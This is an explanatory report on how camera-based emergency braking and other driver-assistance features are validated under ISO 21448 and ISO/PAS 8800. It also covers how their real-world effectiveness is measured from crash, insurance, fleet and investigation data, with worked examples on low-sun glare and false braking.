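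Developers shrink the known hazardous area by improving the system or restricting its use, and the unknown hazardous area by finding the scenarios in it. For the makers of two cars, scenarios with pedestrians wearing reflective strips may have been in the unknown hazardous area until Kidd and Spivey tested the cars. Nobody can list the scenarios that are still unknown, but a developer can estimate how often a car encounters a hazardous one.

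### The ISO 21448 procedure for a camera-based AEB

#### Define the function and its operating conditions

The example is a car with one forward camera and no radar. Its AEB responds to vehicles ahead at 30 to 100 km/h, by day and night, and can brake at 9 metres per second squared. The maker also has to specify the conditions the system must handle, including how low the sun may be. ISO 34503 gives a structure for describing these conditions. It is meant for automated driving, but a maker can also use it for driver assistance.

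If the maker's specification leaves out low sun, ISO calls the omission an insufficiency of specification, and the maker needs to add a requirement. If the specification includes low sun but the camera doesn't work properly in it, the system has a performance insufficiency and needs to be improved.

#### Identify the hazards

The AEB can brake when nothing is there, or fail to brake for a real vehicle. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) rated the equivalent hazards for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian AEB that runs in a simulator. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but easy to control, since the driver can brake, and braking when nothing is there as less severe but almost impossible to control.

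The second rating fits the example car, because its driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind if the AEB brakes hard for no reason. The first rating is too favourable in low sun, because the sun dazzles the driver as well as the camera.

#### List the triggering conditions

A triggering condition is a feature of a driving situation that sets off hazardous behaviour in a system without a fault. For the low sun, the chain of events is:

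1. Sunlight saturates part of the camera image.
2. The network's score for a stopped car falls below the threshold.
3. The software reports no vehicle, so the AEB doesn't brake.
4. The car hits the stopped vehicle unless the driver brakes.

In the shadow example, the chain of events starts when a bridge casts a dark, sharp-edged shadow on bright concrete and the network misclassifies it as the back of a lorry. ISO gives a similar example, in which an AEB system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle.

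A weakness may do no harm until a particular condition occurs. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a cruise control radar with too narrow a field of view. The weakness has an effect only when there is a slower vehicle ahead on a bend, which the radar then detects late.

Engineers can work through the system one part at a time to avoid relying on memory. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 to a Level 3 highway system and lists triggering events separately for the camera, the radar, the maps, each main algorithm and the driver.

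The next step is to find out which candidates matter. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes running each test with and without the suspected condition, and finding the level at which it starts to affect the result. Suppose the example car needs 0.3 seconds to recognise a vehicle before it brakes. To stop in time, it must detect the vehicle at least 28 metres away at 72 km/h and 51 metres away at 100 km/h. If glare from low sun cuts the detection distance to 40 metres, the car still stops from 72 km/h, but from 100 km/h it hits the vehicle at about 51 km/h. Testing only at 72 km/h would therefore miss the hazard.

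#### Set acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion is the level of risk that is tolerable, and a validation target is a test result the maker uses to argue that the system meets the criterion. ISO's examples of both use letters instead of numbers, such as no hazardous behaviour in "a Y hour endurance run". Abbaspour and colleagues list principles for choosing a criterion: the new system should be at least as good as the existing one, its benefits should outweigh any new risks, the risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, or the system should add almost nothing to people's natural risk of death.

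Suppose the maker decides that the AEB may brake hard for no reason at most once per 100,000 hours. A car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year at an average of 60 km/h drives for 250 hours, so a million such cars would have up to 2,500 false emergency stops a year. If another car is following too closely to stop in time in one case out of ten, up to 250 of those stops would end in a rear-end crash. To judge whether that number is acceptable, the maker needs to know how many crashes the AEB prevents.

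If false stops occur at the limit of one per 100,000 hours, the chance of having none in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/100,000). This chance falls to 5% at about 300,000 hours, so driving that long without a false stop shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. At 60 km/h, this is 18 million kilometres, which would take a hundred test cars 375 days at eight hours a day.

A system must also be much better than the criterion to be likely to pass. One that only just meets it has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 hours without an event, and one ten times better has a 74% chance. The maker can instead plan a test that allows one event, which takes about 474,000 hours.

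The choice of criterion changes how far the car must be driven in the test. Abbaspour and colleagues use one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. That is six times as lenient as one per 100,000 hours at 60 km/h, and a maker could demonstrate it in 3 million kilometres. A narrower definition of an event, such as only false braking that slows the car by more than 10 km/h, may also lower the count without any change to the car.

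An average over all driving can also hide a high risk in one condition. At 50 degrees north in spring and autumn, the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon for about an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset. If people drove equally at all hours and in all directions, a car would have this low sun within 15 degrees of straight ahead for about 0.7% of its driving time. If all of the car's false stops happened in that light, it could meet the overall criterion and still make a false stop every 700 hours of driving into a low sun. A separate limit for each serious triggering condition avoids this.

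The maker needs a different kind of target for missed vehicles, because real emergencies are rare and test drivers brake before the AEB has to. It can check whether the camera detects each vehicle ahead in time. To show that the camera misses fewer than 1% of vehicles in low sun, the team needs 299 encounters without a miss, according to the formula for clean runs given earlier. The encounters must be drawn at random from the roads and vehicles that drivers meet.

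#### Test the known scenarios

ISO has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning and actuation, and then for the whole system. The example car could go through them as follows:

- For sensing, testers drive towards parked vehicles at sunrise and compare the distance at which the camera detects them with satellite positions.
- For planning, engineers feed the software a false vehicle for one frame, then for longer periods, to find out how long it must last before the AEB brakes.
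- For actuation, the car receives a command for full braking, and testers measure how quickly the deceleration builds up.
- For the whole system, the car approaches a soft dummy car on a track with a low sun behind it.

The last test is slow because, at the latitude in the example, the sun is between 5 and 10 degrees above the horizon for only about half an hour each morning and evening. At ten minutes a run, a laboratory can do three runs each morning and three each evening, so 299 runs would take about 50 clear days. Most laboratories will do a few such runs and use them to check a faster method.

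#### Search for unknown scenarios

Finding a triggering condition that nobody has thought of is harder. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2023) points out that ISO lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for discovering new conditions. The paper's method uses a Bayesian network, which models how known conditions change the probability that perception fails. A statistical test shows where the model doesn't explain the failures. Experts then examine those scenes, suggest other possible causes, add them to the model and repeat the test.

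Suppose the model predicts two missed vehicles in a set of drives through low sun, and the camera misses nine. If the model were right, the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 4,000, so something missing from the model is probably also causing failures. The experts might notice that the road was wet in seven of the nine cases and add reflections from water to the list of causes. The method depends on having recordings of the failures and on experts recognising the cause.

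A simpler way to collect such scenes is to run the AEB software during ordinary test drives without letting it control the brakes. The team then reviews every case in which the software would have braked but the driver did not, and every case in which the driver braked hard for a vehicle the software had not reported. This method does not identify cases in which the driver and the software both miss the same vehicle and no crash occurs.

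#### Change the system or release it

If the remaining risk is too high, the maker can improve the system, restrict its use, hand control back to the driver or make misuse less likely. A change that reduces one hazard can make the other worse. Suppose the example AEB brakes once it has detected a vehicle in five consecutive frames, and bridge shadows sometimes make it detect a vehicle that isn't there for eight frames. Waiting for ten frames would prevent those false stops. At 30 frames per second, it would also delay real braking by 0.17 seconds. A car braking from 72 km/h that would otherwise have stopped just short of the vehicle ahead would then hit it at about 28 km/h.

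A shadow returns no radar echo, so adding a radar and requiring it to agree with the camera can reduce false braking. The size of the reduction depends on whether the two sensors' errors are independent. If the camera reports a false vehicle once per 1,000 hours and the radar independently has a false echo in the same place 1% of the time, both are wrong together once per 100,000 hours. But the bridge that casts the shadow also returns an echo, and if the software accepts that echo half the time, the car brakes for nothing once per 2,000 hours. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for weaknesses that cause a hazard only in combination. Requiring the sensors to agree also doesn't help the system detect the car that the camera misses in low sun.

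After each change, the team repeats the affected steps, compares the results with the acceptance criteria and recommends whether to release the system. An assessor should also ask for the rejected versions and failed tests, because a file containing only the final clean result doesn't show how many attempts it took. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on what the maker must do after release.

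### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards and starts from what they require of the AI component. In the example, the network might have to detect vehicles at least 60 metres away when the sun is 5 degrees above the horizon. If it can do this only when the sun is at 10 degrees or higher, the developers must report that limit to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then add a sensor or restrict the function.

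#### Data sets

ISO requires developers to trace each data set requirement to a safety requirement. A size requirement alone is weak. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 fully labelled images. By the estimate above, only about 70 of 10,000 images picked at random from ordinary driving would be taken facing a low sun. The data set for the example AEB needs a minimum number of low-sun images, with vehicles of different colours at different distances, and images of shadows with no vehicle in them.

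*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the process to a network that detects road signs, concentrating on stop signs. The data set has about 52,000 images of German road signs in 43 classes. Hawkins also lists levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage, and requires samples of every viable combination. These levels give 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 across the 43 classes. Some are impossible, but the original data set still has fewer images than there are combinations.

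Too few of the original images showed heavy rain, so the developers made synthetic images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. They checked a random sample of the AI-generated images for realism. This is a practical way to fill gaps, but people can judge only whether an image looks realistic to them. If the artificial glare misses an effect that real glare has on the camera's sensor, the network may learn to handle only artificial glare.

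#### Training and testing

Developers record their training decisions and the reasons for them. In Hawkins' example, the developers trained many networks, kept those that met the requirements on internal test data, and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. For AEB, that choice determines how much of one hazard the maker accepts to reduce the other, so the safety team should make it with the network's developers.

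A separate group then prepares the verification data, so that the developers can't tune the network to it. The group also adds difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and poor light. The network is scored by mean average precision, which combines how well it finds, classifies and locates objects and has a maximum of 1. The chosen network scored at least 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

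The haze result is useful for comparing networks but hard to relate to conditions on a road. If a setting of 0.5 halves the contrast of the whole image, a sign 80 metres away loses as much contrast as it would in real fog with a visibility of about 350 metres. But real fog fades distant objects more than near ones, which a uniform haze doesn't reproduce. Hawkins wanted to show that the network is no worse than a competent driver at spotting stop signs in fog. A score on hazy images can't show that unless drivers take a comparable test.

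#### From single images to the whole car

Scores for single images can hide serious failures. One of Hawkins' requirements is to detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. If twenty signs each appear in the same number of frames, a network could meet this requirement by detecting nineteen of them every time and never detecting the twentieth. Borg and colleagues partly prevent this by requiring that, in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK miss a pedestrian in at most one image. But a network that never detects one pedestrian in a hundred could still meet that requirement.

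An error rate that is low per image can also be far above a limit set per hour. SMIRK's requirements allow one false pedestrian per 1,000 images at 10 images a second, counting only images taken while the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from collision. If the radar reports such an object for 1% of driving time, the network could produce 0.36 false pedestrians per hour. That is 36,000 times the example limit of one false stop per 100,000 hours. The rest of the system would have to filter out nearly all of them, and the maker needs evidence that it does.

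The same problem can occur within a single requirement. For their motorway example, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification per ten hours. The software classifies the car's location at least five times a second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours. Even at 180,000 classifications, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, so only the limit of one per ten hours has any effect.

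#### Safety arguments and monitoring

Developers combine this evidence in an assurance argument, which breaks the claim that the component is safe enough into smaller claims and links each to evidence. Borg and colleagues built one for SMIRK using a University of York method that calls for 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. They found that even a simple system in a very limited setting needed a large safety case. An assessor short of time should first examine the links between claims, such as the step from a score per image to false stops per hour, because a gap there makes the rest of the evidence irrelevant.

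ISO/PAS 8800 also covers the system in use. In Abbaspour and colleagues' example, the software alerts the driver and slows the car if its confidence that the road is a permitted one drops below 0.80. This helps only if the confidence falls when the software is wrong. A network can mistake a shadow for a lorry with high confidence, so SMIRK has a separate check for input unlike its training data. If developers retrain a network, they must validate it and have it approved again before cars receive it.

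### Track tests, simulation, replay and fleet data

No single method can show that the example AEB is safe enough in low sun, so a maker can use each method for what it does best.

| Method | What it can show | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track test | Whether the whole car brakes in real sunlight | Time, equipment and clear mornings | It covers few scenes and uses an artificial vehicle |
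| Simulation | How the result changes as the sun moves degree by degree | Building the model and checking it against reality | The network may react differently to computer-generated glare |
| Replay of recorded drives | How often new software would brake on the same roads | Recording, storage and labelling | The recorded scene can't respond to the braking |
| Fleet data | How often problems occur across many roads and drivers | Data transmission and review | Cars may upload only what the software notices |

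#### Simulation

A simulator can repeat an approach thousands of times with the sun in slightly different positions. It also provides the exact position of every object, which testers on a real road can only measure approximately. ISO 34502 gives a framework for choosing and evaluating such scenarios. Like ISO 34503, it is meant for automated driving.

The results depend on whether the simulated images affect the network as real ones would. Borg and colleagues found that training on synthetic images limits the validity of the negative examples in particular, the objects the network should ignore. A simulator contains only the objects and textures that someone has modelled, while real roads have many other things that might look like a person. A simulation of the example AEB is therefore likely to give better evidence about whether it misses vehicles than about whether it brakes for shadows.

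A laboratory can check a simulator by reproducing a set of real track runs and comparing the detection distance in each real run with that in its simulated copy. Comparing only the averages could hide errors that cancel out, such as white cars being too easy to detect and dark cars too hard. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies triggering-condition analysis to a collision avoidance function on a mobile hardware-in-the-loop platform, which combines real hardware with simulation. Such a platform can expose computer delays that a pure simulation might miss, but any synthetic images it uses have the same limits as those in a pure simulation.

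#### Replay

Replay is well suited to counting false braking. If nothing dangerous happened on a recorded drive, every emergency braking command is false. A hundred computers that each process video at ten times normal speed could run new software through 300,000 hours of recordings in less than two weeks, while a hundred cars would need more than a year to drive that many hours.

Storage is a problem because a 2-megapixel camera that records 30 uncompressed images a second at 12 bits per pixel produces about 324 gigabytes an hour, or 97 petabytes in 300,000 hours. Compression reduces this but may remove details that the network uses. If the maker moves the camera or changes its lens, the recordings may no longer represent what the car's camera captures.

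Replay also can't show what happens after the software brakes, because the recorded car carries on as before. And if developers correct every false stop they find and run the same recordings again, the result will improve even if the software is no better on other roads. The final count of false stops therefore has to come from recordings that the developers have never used.

#### Fleet data

If 100,000 customers' cars ran the new software without letting it brake, they would cover 300,000 hours in about four and a half days. They would also encounter far more kinds of road and weather than a test fleet. No maker can upload all the video, so the cars must select what to send. A false stop is easy to select because the software issues a braking command. If the software misses a vehicle and the driver slows gently, there may be no trace of the miss, so fleet data can make misses seem rarer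 than they are.

A reasonable plan for the example AEB would use simulation to find the hardest sun positions, a few track runs to check the simulator, replay to count false stops after each change, and fleet data to look for conditions nobody had listed.

### Criticisms and replies

ISO lets the maker decide how safe is safe enough, so the result of applying the acceptance principles depends on the figures the maker puts in. A maker could compare its AEB with the average car on the road, including old cars without AEB, or with the best system on sale, and reach opposite conclusions. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the principles "ensure" that the remaining risk is no greater than with a competent human driver or the existing system. The principles can also conflict, as when an AEB prevents many crashes but injures a few people who would otherwise have been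 safe.

ISO has fair reasons for not setting a single limit. One limit would not suit both a brief steering correction and an emergency stop, or every country's traffic, and ISO defines unreasonable risk by what a society considers acceptable. But these reasons don't explain why the maker should judge what is acceptable. A buyer can reduce the problem by agreeing the criteria, the definition of an event and the reasons for both with the maker before testing begins, because a maker who sets the limit afterwards can choose one that the car has already met.

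No search method can prove that a developer has found every hazardous scenario. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* describes the number of triggering conditions in the real world as infinite. A long drive without an event puts an upper bound on how often unknown conditions cause trouble, but it doesn't identify them, and the bound applies only to similar roads, weather and software.

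Statistics can also help a developer judge when to stop searching. Suppose test drives produce 40 false activations, and 12 of them have a trigger that occurred only once. Good–Turing estimation puts the chance that the next false activation will have a new trigger at about 12 ÷ 40, or 30%, so the search is far from complete. With only one such trigger, the chance would be about 2.5%. The estimate assumes that the drives are a random sample and that engineers classify the triggers consistently.

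A third criticism is that the standards say too little about how to do the work. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found that the forerunner of ISO 21448 listed aspects of perception to test but not how to test them. ISO argues in ISO/PAS 8800 that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements. This is a good reason not to prescribe one kind of network or one score, but the lack of detail makes conformity hard to interpret. For example, two makers can both follow ISO 21448 even if one allows at most one false stop per 100,000 hours and the other allows one per 1,000.

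ISO is preparing more practical guidance. Work on two technical reports began on 2 June 2026, according to the project pages *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* from DIN, the German standards body. Technical reports give information but set no requirements, so an assessor will still have to read the maker's criteria and evidence after they are published.

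## Checking performance after the cars are sold

Before release, a maker can only estimate how often a system will fail on customers' roads. A million cars in use are driven for about 250 million hours a year, enough to measure even rare failures if someone records them. There are five kinds of record, each with its own main bias.

| Evidence | What it counts | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Police crash reports | Crashes of cars with and without the system | Cars with the system are newer and may have different drivers |
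| Insurance claims | Claims per insured car | Many claims are for crashes the system couldn't have prevented, which dilutes its effect |
| Incident reports | Events that owners and makers report | Many events go unreported, and there is no record of uneventful driving to compare them with |
| Defect investigations | Failures in particular models | They usually start from complaints, so they miss failures that drivers don't notice |
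| Makers' fleet data | Activations, braking and driver behaviour | The maker chooses what to record and publish |

Fleet data are the best source for showing whether a system was on. Crash studies usually count a car as equipped if it left the factory with the system, even if the owner switched it off. They therefore measure the effect of fitting a system, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it.

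### Comparing crash rates

Police reports don't show how far a car has driven, so researchers use a method called quasi-induced exposure to estimate how much each group of cars was on the road. They count crashes that the system shouldn't affect, usually those in which the car was hit from behind.

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, published *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* in 2025. The study linked 98 million vehicles from nine makers to police reports from 16 US states for 2016 to 2023. Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit a vehicle ahead in 115,248 crashes and were hit from behind in 364,432, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without AEB, the ratio was 0.76. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, an apparent 58% reduction in crashes into a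 vehicle ahead.

Newer cars crash less for other reasons too, so PARTS adjusted for model year, driver age, weather and other factors. The table compares its adjusted estimates with unadjusted reductions calculated in the same way from its crash counts.

| System | Type of crash | Unadjusted reduction | Adjusted reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Hitting a vehicle ahead | 58% | 49% (48–50%) |
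| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 26% | 9% (3–14%) |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | 32% | 5% (3–8%) |
| The same with lane centring | Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | 40% | 4% (1–8%) |

The adjustment changes the AEB result only moderately but removes most of the apparent benefit of the lane systems. A small error in the adjustment could therefore eliminate the remaining 4 or 5% benefit, or double it. The confidence intervals account for chance but not for such errors. Some adjustments also use poor data. In August 2026, IIHS reported that police usually fail to note phone use in crash reports, so a study that adjusts for distraction may correct for little of it.

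The choice of comparison crash can also bias the estimate. Suppose AEB's hard braking makes a car 5% more likely to be hit from behind. The true reduction in crashes into vehicles ahead would then be about 46%, not the estimated 49%. Cars with lane keeping usually have AEB too, so the same increase could make a lane keeping system that has no effect appear to prevent 5% of road departures.

NHTSA's *PARTS* reports a check on this for AEB. An analysis using each vehicle's mileage and data sent from the cars estimated the reduction at 50%, compared with 48% from the usual method.

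### Emergency braking for vehicles ahead

AEB has the strongest evidence of any function here. Its crash reduction rose from 46% in model years 2015–2017 to 52% in 2021–2023. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries (54–57%), but only 42% in those with serious or fatal injuries (36–47%). The most severe crashes often happen at speeds too high for AEB to handle.

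The University of Michigan's transport research institute (UMTRI, 2026) matched about 12 million General Motors (GM) vehicles from model years 2020–2024 to more than 700,000 crashes in 18 states. It estimated a 57% reduction in rear-end injury crashes. Its summary doesn't include a confidence interval, but the estimate is close to the PARTS estimate for similar injuries.

PARTS also compared road results with track results from NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program. Models that failed either of two braking tests had less effective AEB on the road. This is evidence that track tests predict something about real crashes, though these were not ISO tests and many models had no usable result.

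The road results also show where the tests are too narrow. AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes into motorcycles, buses and lorries than into cars, although PARTS had few such crashes to study. AEB was also less effective on bends, in the dark and in bad weather. ISO 22733-1 uses a straight path, and ISO 22839 limits its requirements to dry roads, so testing to either standard would miss most of these differences.

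PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked more closely at the conditions in 495,253 crashes into a vehicle ahead. Cars with AEB made up a larger share of these crashes than expected on bends and on ice or snow, but not on wet roads. The study didn't measure effectiveness, and the winter result may partly reflect how common AEB is in snowy states. The finding on bends is more convincing because the results of both studies agree.

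#### What insurance claims add

Insurers record many minor crashes that are never reported to the police. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports a study of 2015–2023 Mazdas by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute. Claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower with AEB for vehicles ahead, and 39% lower with the largest package, which included pedestrian and reversing AEB. But the larger packages came on newer cars with better versions of the older features, so the added features don't explain the whole difference.

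The average cost of a claim rose with most packages, but this can happen even if the systems made no crash worse. Suppose a group of cars has 60 claims of $2,000 and 40 of $10,000, and AEB prevents 30 of the $2,000 claims. The average claim rises from $5,200 to about $6,600, while the total cost falls by about 12%. An assessor should compare the number of claims and their total cost, not the average.

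HLDI found no clear effect from systems that display traffic signs, including speed limits. Few of the cars had the feature, so the study is weak evidence either way.

### Pedestrian braking by day and night

Estimates for pedestrian AEB vary widely. PARTS found a 9% reduction, while UMTRI found 35% fewer injury crashes for GM's system. The PARTS figure may be lower partly because the study included systems from as early as 2015 and counted cyclists and scooter users, whom some pedestrian systems may not recognise.

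In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) studied models on which the system was optional. This makes the comparison fairer, since the cars with and without it are otherwise similar, but buyers who pay for a safety option may also drive more carefully. IIHS reports that the pedestrian crash rate was 27% lower overall for cars with the system.

Cicchino had lighting details for nearly 650 of the crashes. According to Automotive Fleet's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems fail to reduce crashes after dark*, the system reduced the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference at night on unlit roads. With so few crashes, Cicchino could have missed a small benefit in the dark, but is less likely to have missed a large one. The result also fits the poor braking that Kidd and Spivey measured on unlit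 tracks.

Newer cars may do better. ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* describes tests of four sedans from 2024 and 2025, which AAA, the American motoring organisation, ran in daylight and darkness. Carscoops reports that the cars avoided 60% of collisions at night, whereas AAA had called the systems it tested in 2019 "completely ineffective at night". Track tests of four cars can't establish that newer models have a lower crash rate, but the results are a good reason to repeat the crash study with recent models.

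### Lane keeping

Lane keeping has a small effect in most studies. PARTS found a 5% reduction in road departures and a 9% reduction (interval 5–13%) in crashes with moderate or worse injuries. UMTRI found a 14% reduction in injury crashes for GM vehicles. NHTSA estimated that models with lane keeping were 24% less likely to be involved in fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022, but the interval runs from 2% to 42%, so the true effect could be close to zero.

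One reason for the small effect is that drivers can switch lane keeping off or override it. Another is that many drivers have already lost control when their car leaves the road, and a gentle steering correction can do little for a car that is skidding. ISO 11270 doesn't test this situation. In its straight-road test, the car drifts slowly towards a line. Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data* that drivers had already lost control in 22% of one type of departure crash and 69% of another.

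AEB has an easier task. It usually stays on, a vehicle ahead is easier to detect than a worn lane marking, and even late braking helps.

### ACC with lane centring

IIHS (2024) describes two studies of the same Nissan and BMW models. Neither found good evidence that ACC with lane centring prevents crashes, though it could do so by keeping a longer gap and a steadier course.

HLDI found that 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer property damage claims. Adding ACC, or ACC with lane centring, brought no further reduction. For 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, the reduction was 13% with warning and AEB, and 25% when the cars also had ACC. Lane centring again brought no significant further reduction. HLDI couldn't tell which claims came from motorways, where drivers mostly use these systems.

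Cicchino therefore examined police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. At first the Rogue's system looked very effective. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, front-to-rear crash rates were 49% lower with warning and AEB, 54% lower with ACC added and 62% lower with lane centring as well. The rate of lane departure crashes was 44% lower with the full system.

The improvement was the same on motorways as on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use lane centring. If the system had caused the improvement, it should have been greatest on motorways. The differences were largest in the dark, and Cicchino found that Rogues with lane centring were more likely to have better headlights. For the BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane departure crashes on either kind of road.

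Any assessor can use her check on road type. If a benefit appears on roads where the system is rarely in use, something else probably caused it.

IIHS's president, David Harkey, called such systems "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That fits the evidence for these cars, but the studies don't rule out a modest benefit. If drivers used a system for a fifth of their driving and it prevented a fifth of the crashes during that time, total crashes would fall by only 4%, which is hard to detect. The cars were also 5 to 11 years old when IIHS published the results.

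Carmakers' own data can show what happens while a system is on. LeBlanc's *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* examines GM's Super Cruise, which combines ACC with hands-free lane centring. Sharp slowdowns, above 2.6 metres per second squared, were less common with Super Cruise engaged than with ACC alone or the driver in control. But drivers choose when to engage it, perhaps in calmer traffic, and fewer sharp slowdowns don't necessarily mean fewer crashes. The car reminded the driver to pay attention at least once in 49% of the periods of use.

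### Investigations

#### False braking in Hondas

NHTSA usually begins an investigation with a preliminary evaluation. If the problem looks serious enough, the agency moves on to an engineering analysis before deciding whether to seek a recall. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* describes a case that moved from the first stage to the second.

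In March 2024, NHTSA began looking into complaints that Honda Insights and Passports braked hard with nothing in the way. Honda found 412 reports that might be related. It told NHTSA that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limitations, according to *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a copy of the agency's summary. In 2025 NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of an estimated 295,125 vehicles, which does not mean it had found a defect. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* lists 475 separate reports, with three crashes and eight injuries.

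Honda's explanation could account for some reports, because a driver who hasn't noticed a hazard may mistake correct braking for a false activation. But it wouldn't account for braking on an empty road. Stored camera images and radar data from each activation could show which of these happened, so a buyer has reason to ask whether the car keeps them.

This problem is difficult to find before sale. If the cars had averaged four years on the road at 250 hours a year, 475 reports would amount to one per 620,000 hours, about a sixth of the example limit of one false stop per 100,000 hours. But if drivers reported fewer than one false stop in six, the true rate would be worse than the limit, so complaint counts alone can't establish whether the cars met it.

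Even a single complaint can be useful if it includes a location. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026), the owner of a 2021 Honda Accord, a model outside that investigation, describes sudden braking at two bridges that cast dark shadows on the road. Nobody has verified the account, but it matches a known triggering condition. Engineers could drive under the same bridges at the same time of day, record the camera's output and add the recordings to their tests.

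#### Poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond to it, and how Tesla's software updates had affected its ability to do so. In its manuals, Tesla warns that bright light and bad weather can interfere with the cameras, and makes the driver responsible for watching the road.

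The clause on failure reactions in ISO 21717 doesn't cover glare or fog. Even if the manual warns drivers about these conditions, validation should measure how far away the camera can detect a vehicle or pedestrian in each one, and how soon the software detects that this distance is too short for the car's speed.

### Retesting after a software update

No crash study described here identifies the software version in each car. If an update made AEB worse, the effect would not be visible in the average for that model year. The maker has to look for such changes before and during the release.

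What to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Reasonable minimum to repeat |
|---|---|
| Braking threshold or timing | Track runs around the highest speed at which the car avoided contact, and replay of recorded drives to count false stops |
| Retrained network | All of the above, every recorded failure, new images the developers haven't used, and a random selection of earlier track tests |
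| New camera or lens | Sensing and track tests, with new recordings, since the old ones may no longer apply |
| Warnings or driver monitoring | Tests with ordinary drivers |

The cheapest way to compare versions is replay, in which engineers run the old and new software on the same recordings and review every case where only one of them brakes.

A staged release catches only large errors. Suppose an update doubles the rate of false stops from one to two per 100,000 hours. In 10,000 cars, the expected number of false stops in the first week rises from about 0.5 to 1, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. Across the full fleet of a million cars, it rises from about 48 to 96, which is a clear increase if the cars report each event, but by then every customer has the update.

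UN Regulation No. 156 requires a maker to manage its software versions and assess whether each software update affects an approved system. If it does, the maker has to go back to the approval authority. The United States does not require this approval, but it treats an update that corrects a safety defect as a recall.

A recall by software update needs validating too. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out the update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. Those crashes alone don't prove that the update failed, since an effective update could reduce crashes without preventing all of them. To judge the update, NHTSA needs the crash rate per kilometre on Autopilot before and after it, and evidence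 that drivers became more attentive.

### How field findings reach an ISO standard

Crash findings change an ISO standard only if someone brings them to the committee, usually through a national standards body, and persuades members to revise the text. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, but members can vote to leave it unchanged, as they did with ISO 22839 in 2024. They can propose a revision before the next review, in 2029. If they wait for that review and then take three years to write a new edition, the tests might not reflect PARTS's January 2025 finding about bends until 2032.

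Field data are also often not detailed enough to define a test. A committee that wanted a harder AEB test on bends would need to know which curve radii cause problems, but the police data that PARTS uses don't record the radius. PARTS also keeps individual makers' results anonymous, so the committee can't compare a system that works well on bends with one that doesn't. The committee would need detailed crash reconstructions or makers' own recordings to choose the test's radius and speed.

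Makers and buyers can act without waiting for ISO to revise a standard. GM (2026) says it uses UMTRI's results to refine existing features and choose new ones. A buyer can add a test on a bend, or with a motorcycle target, to the next purchase agreement.
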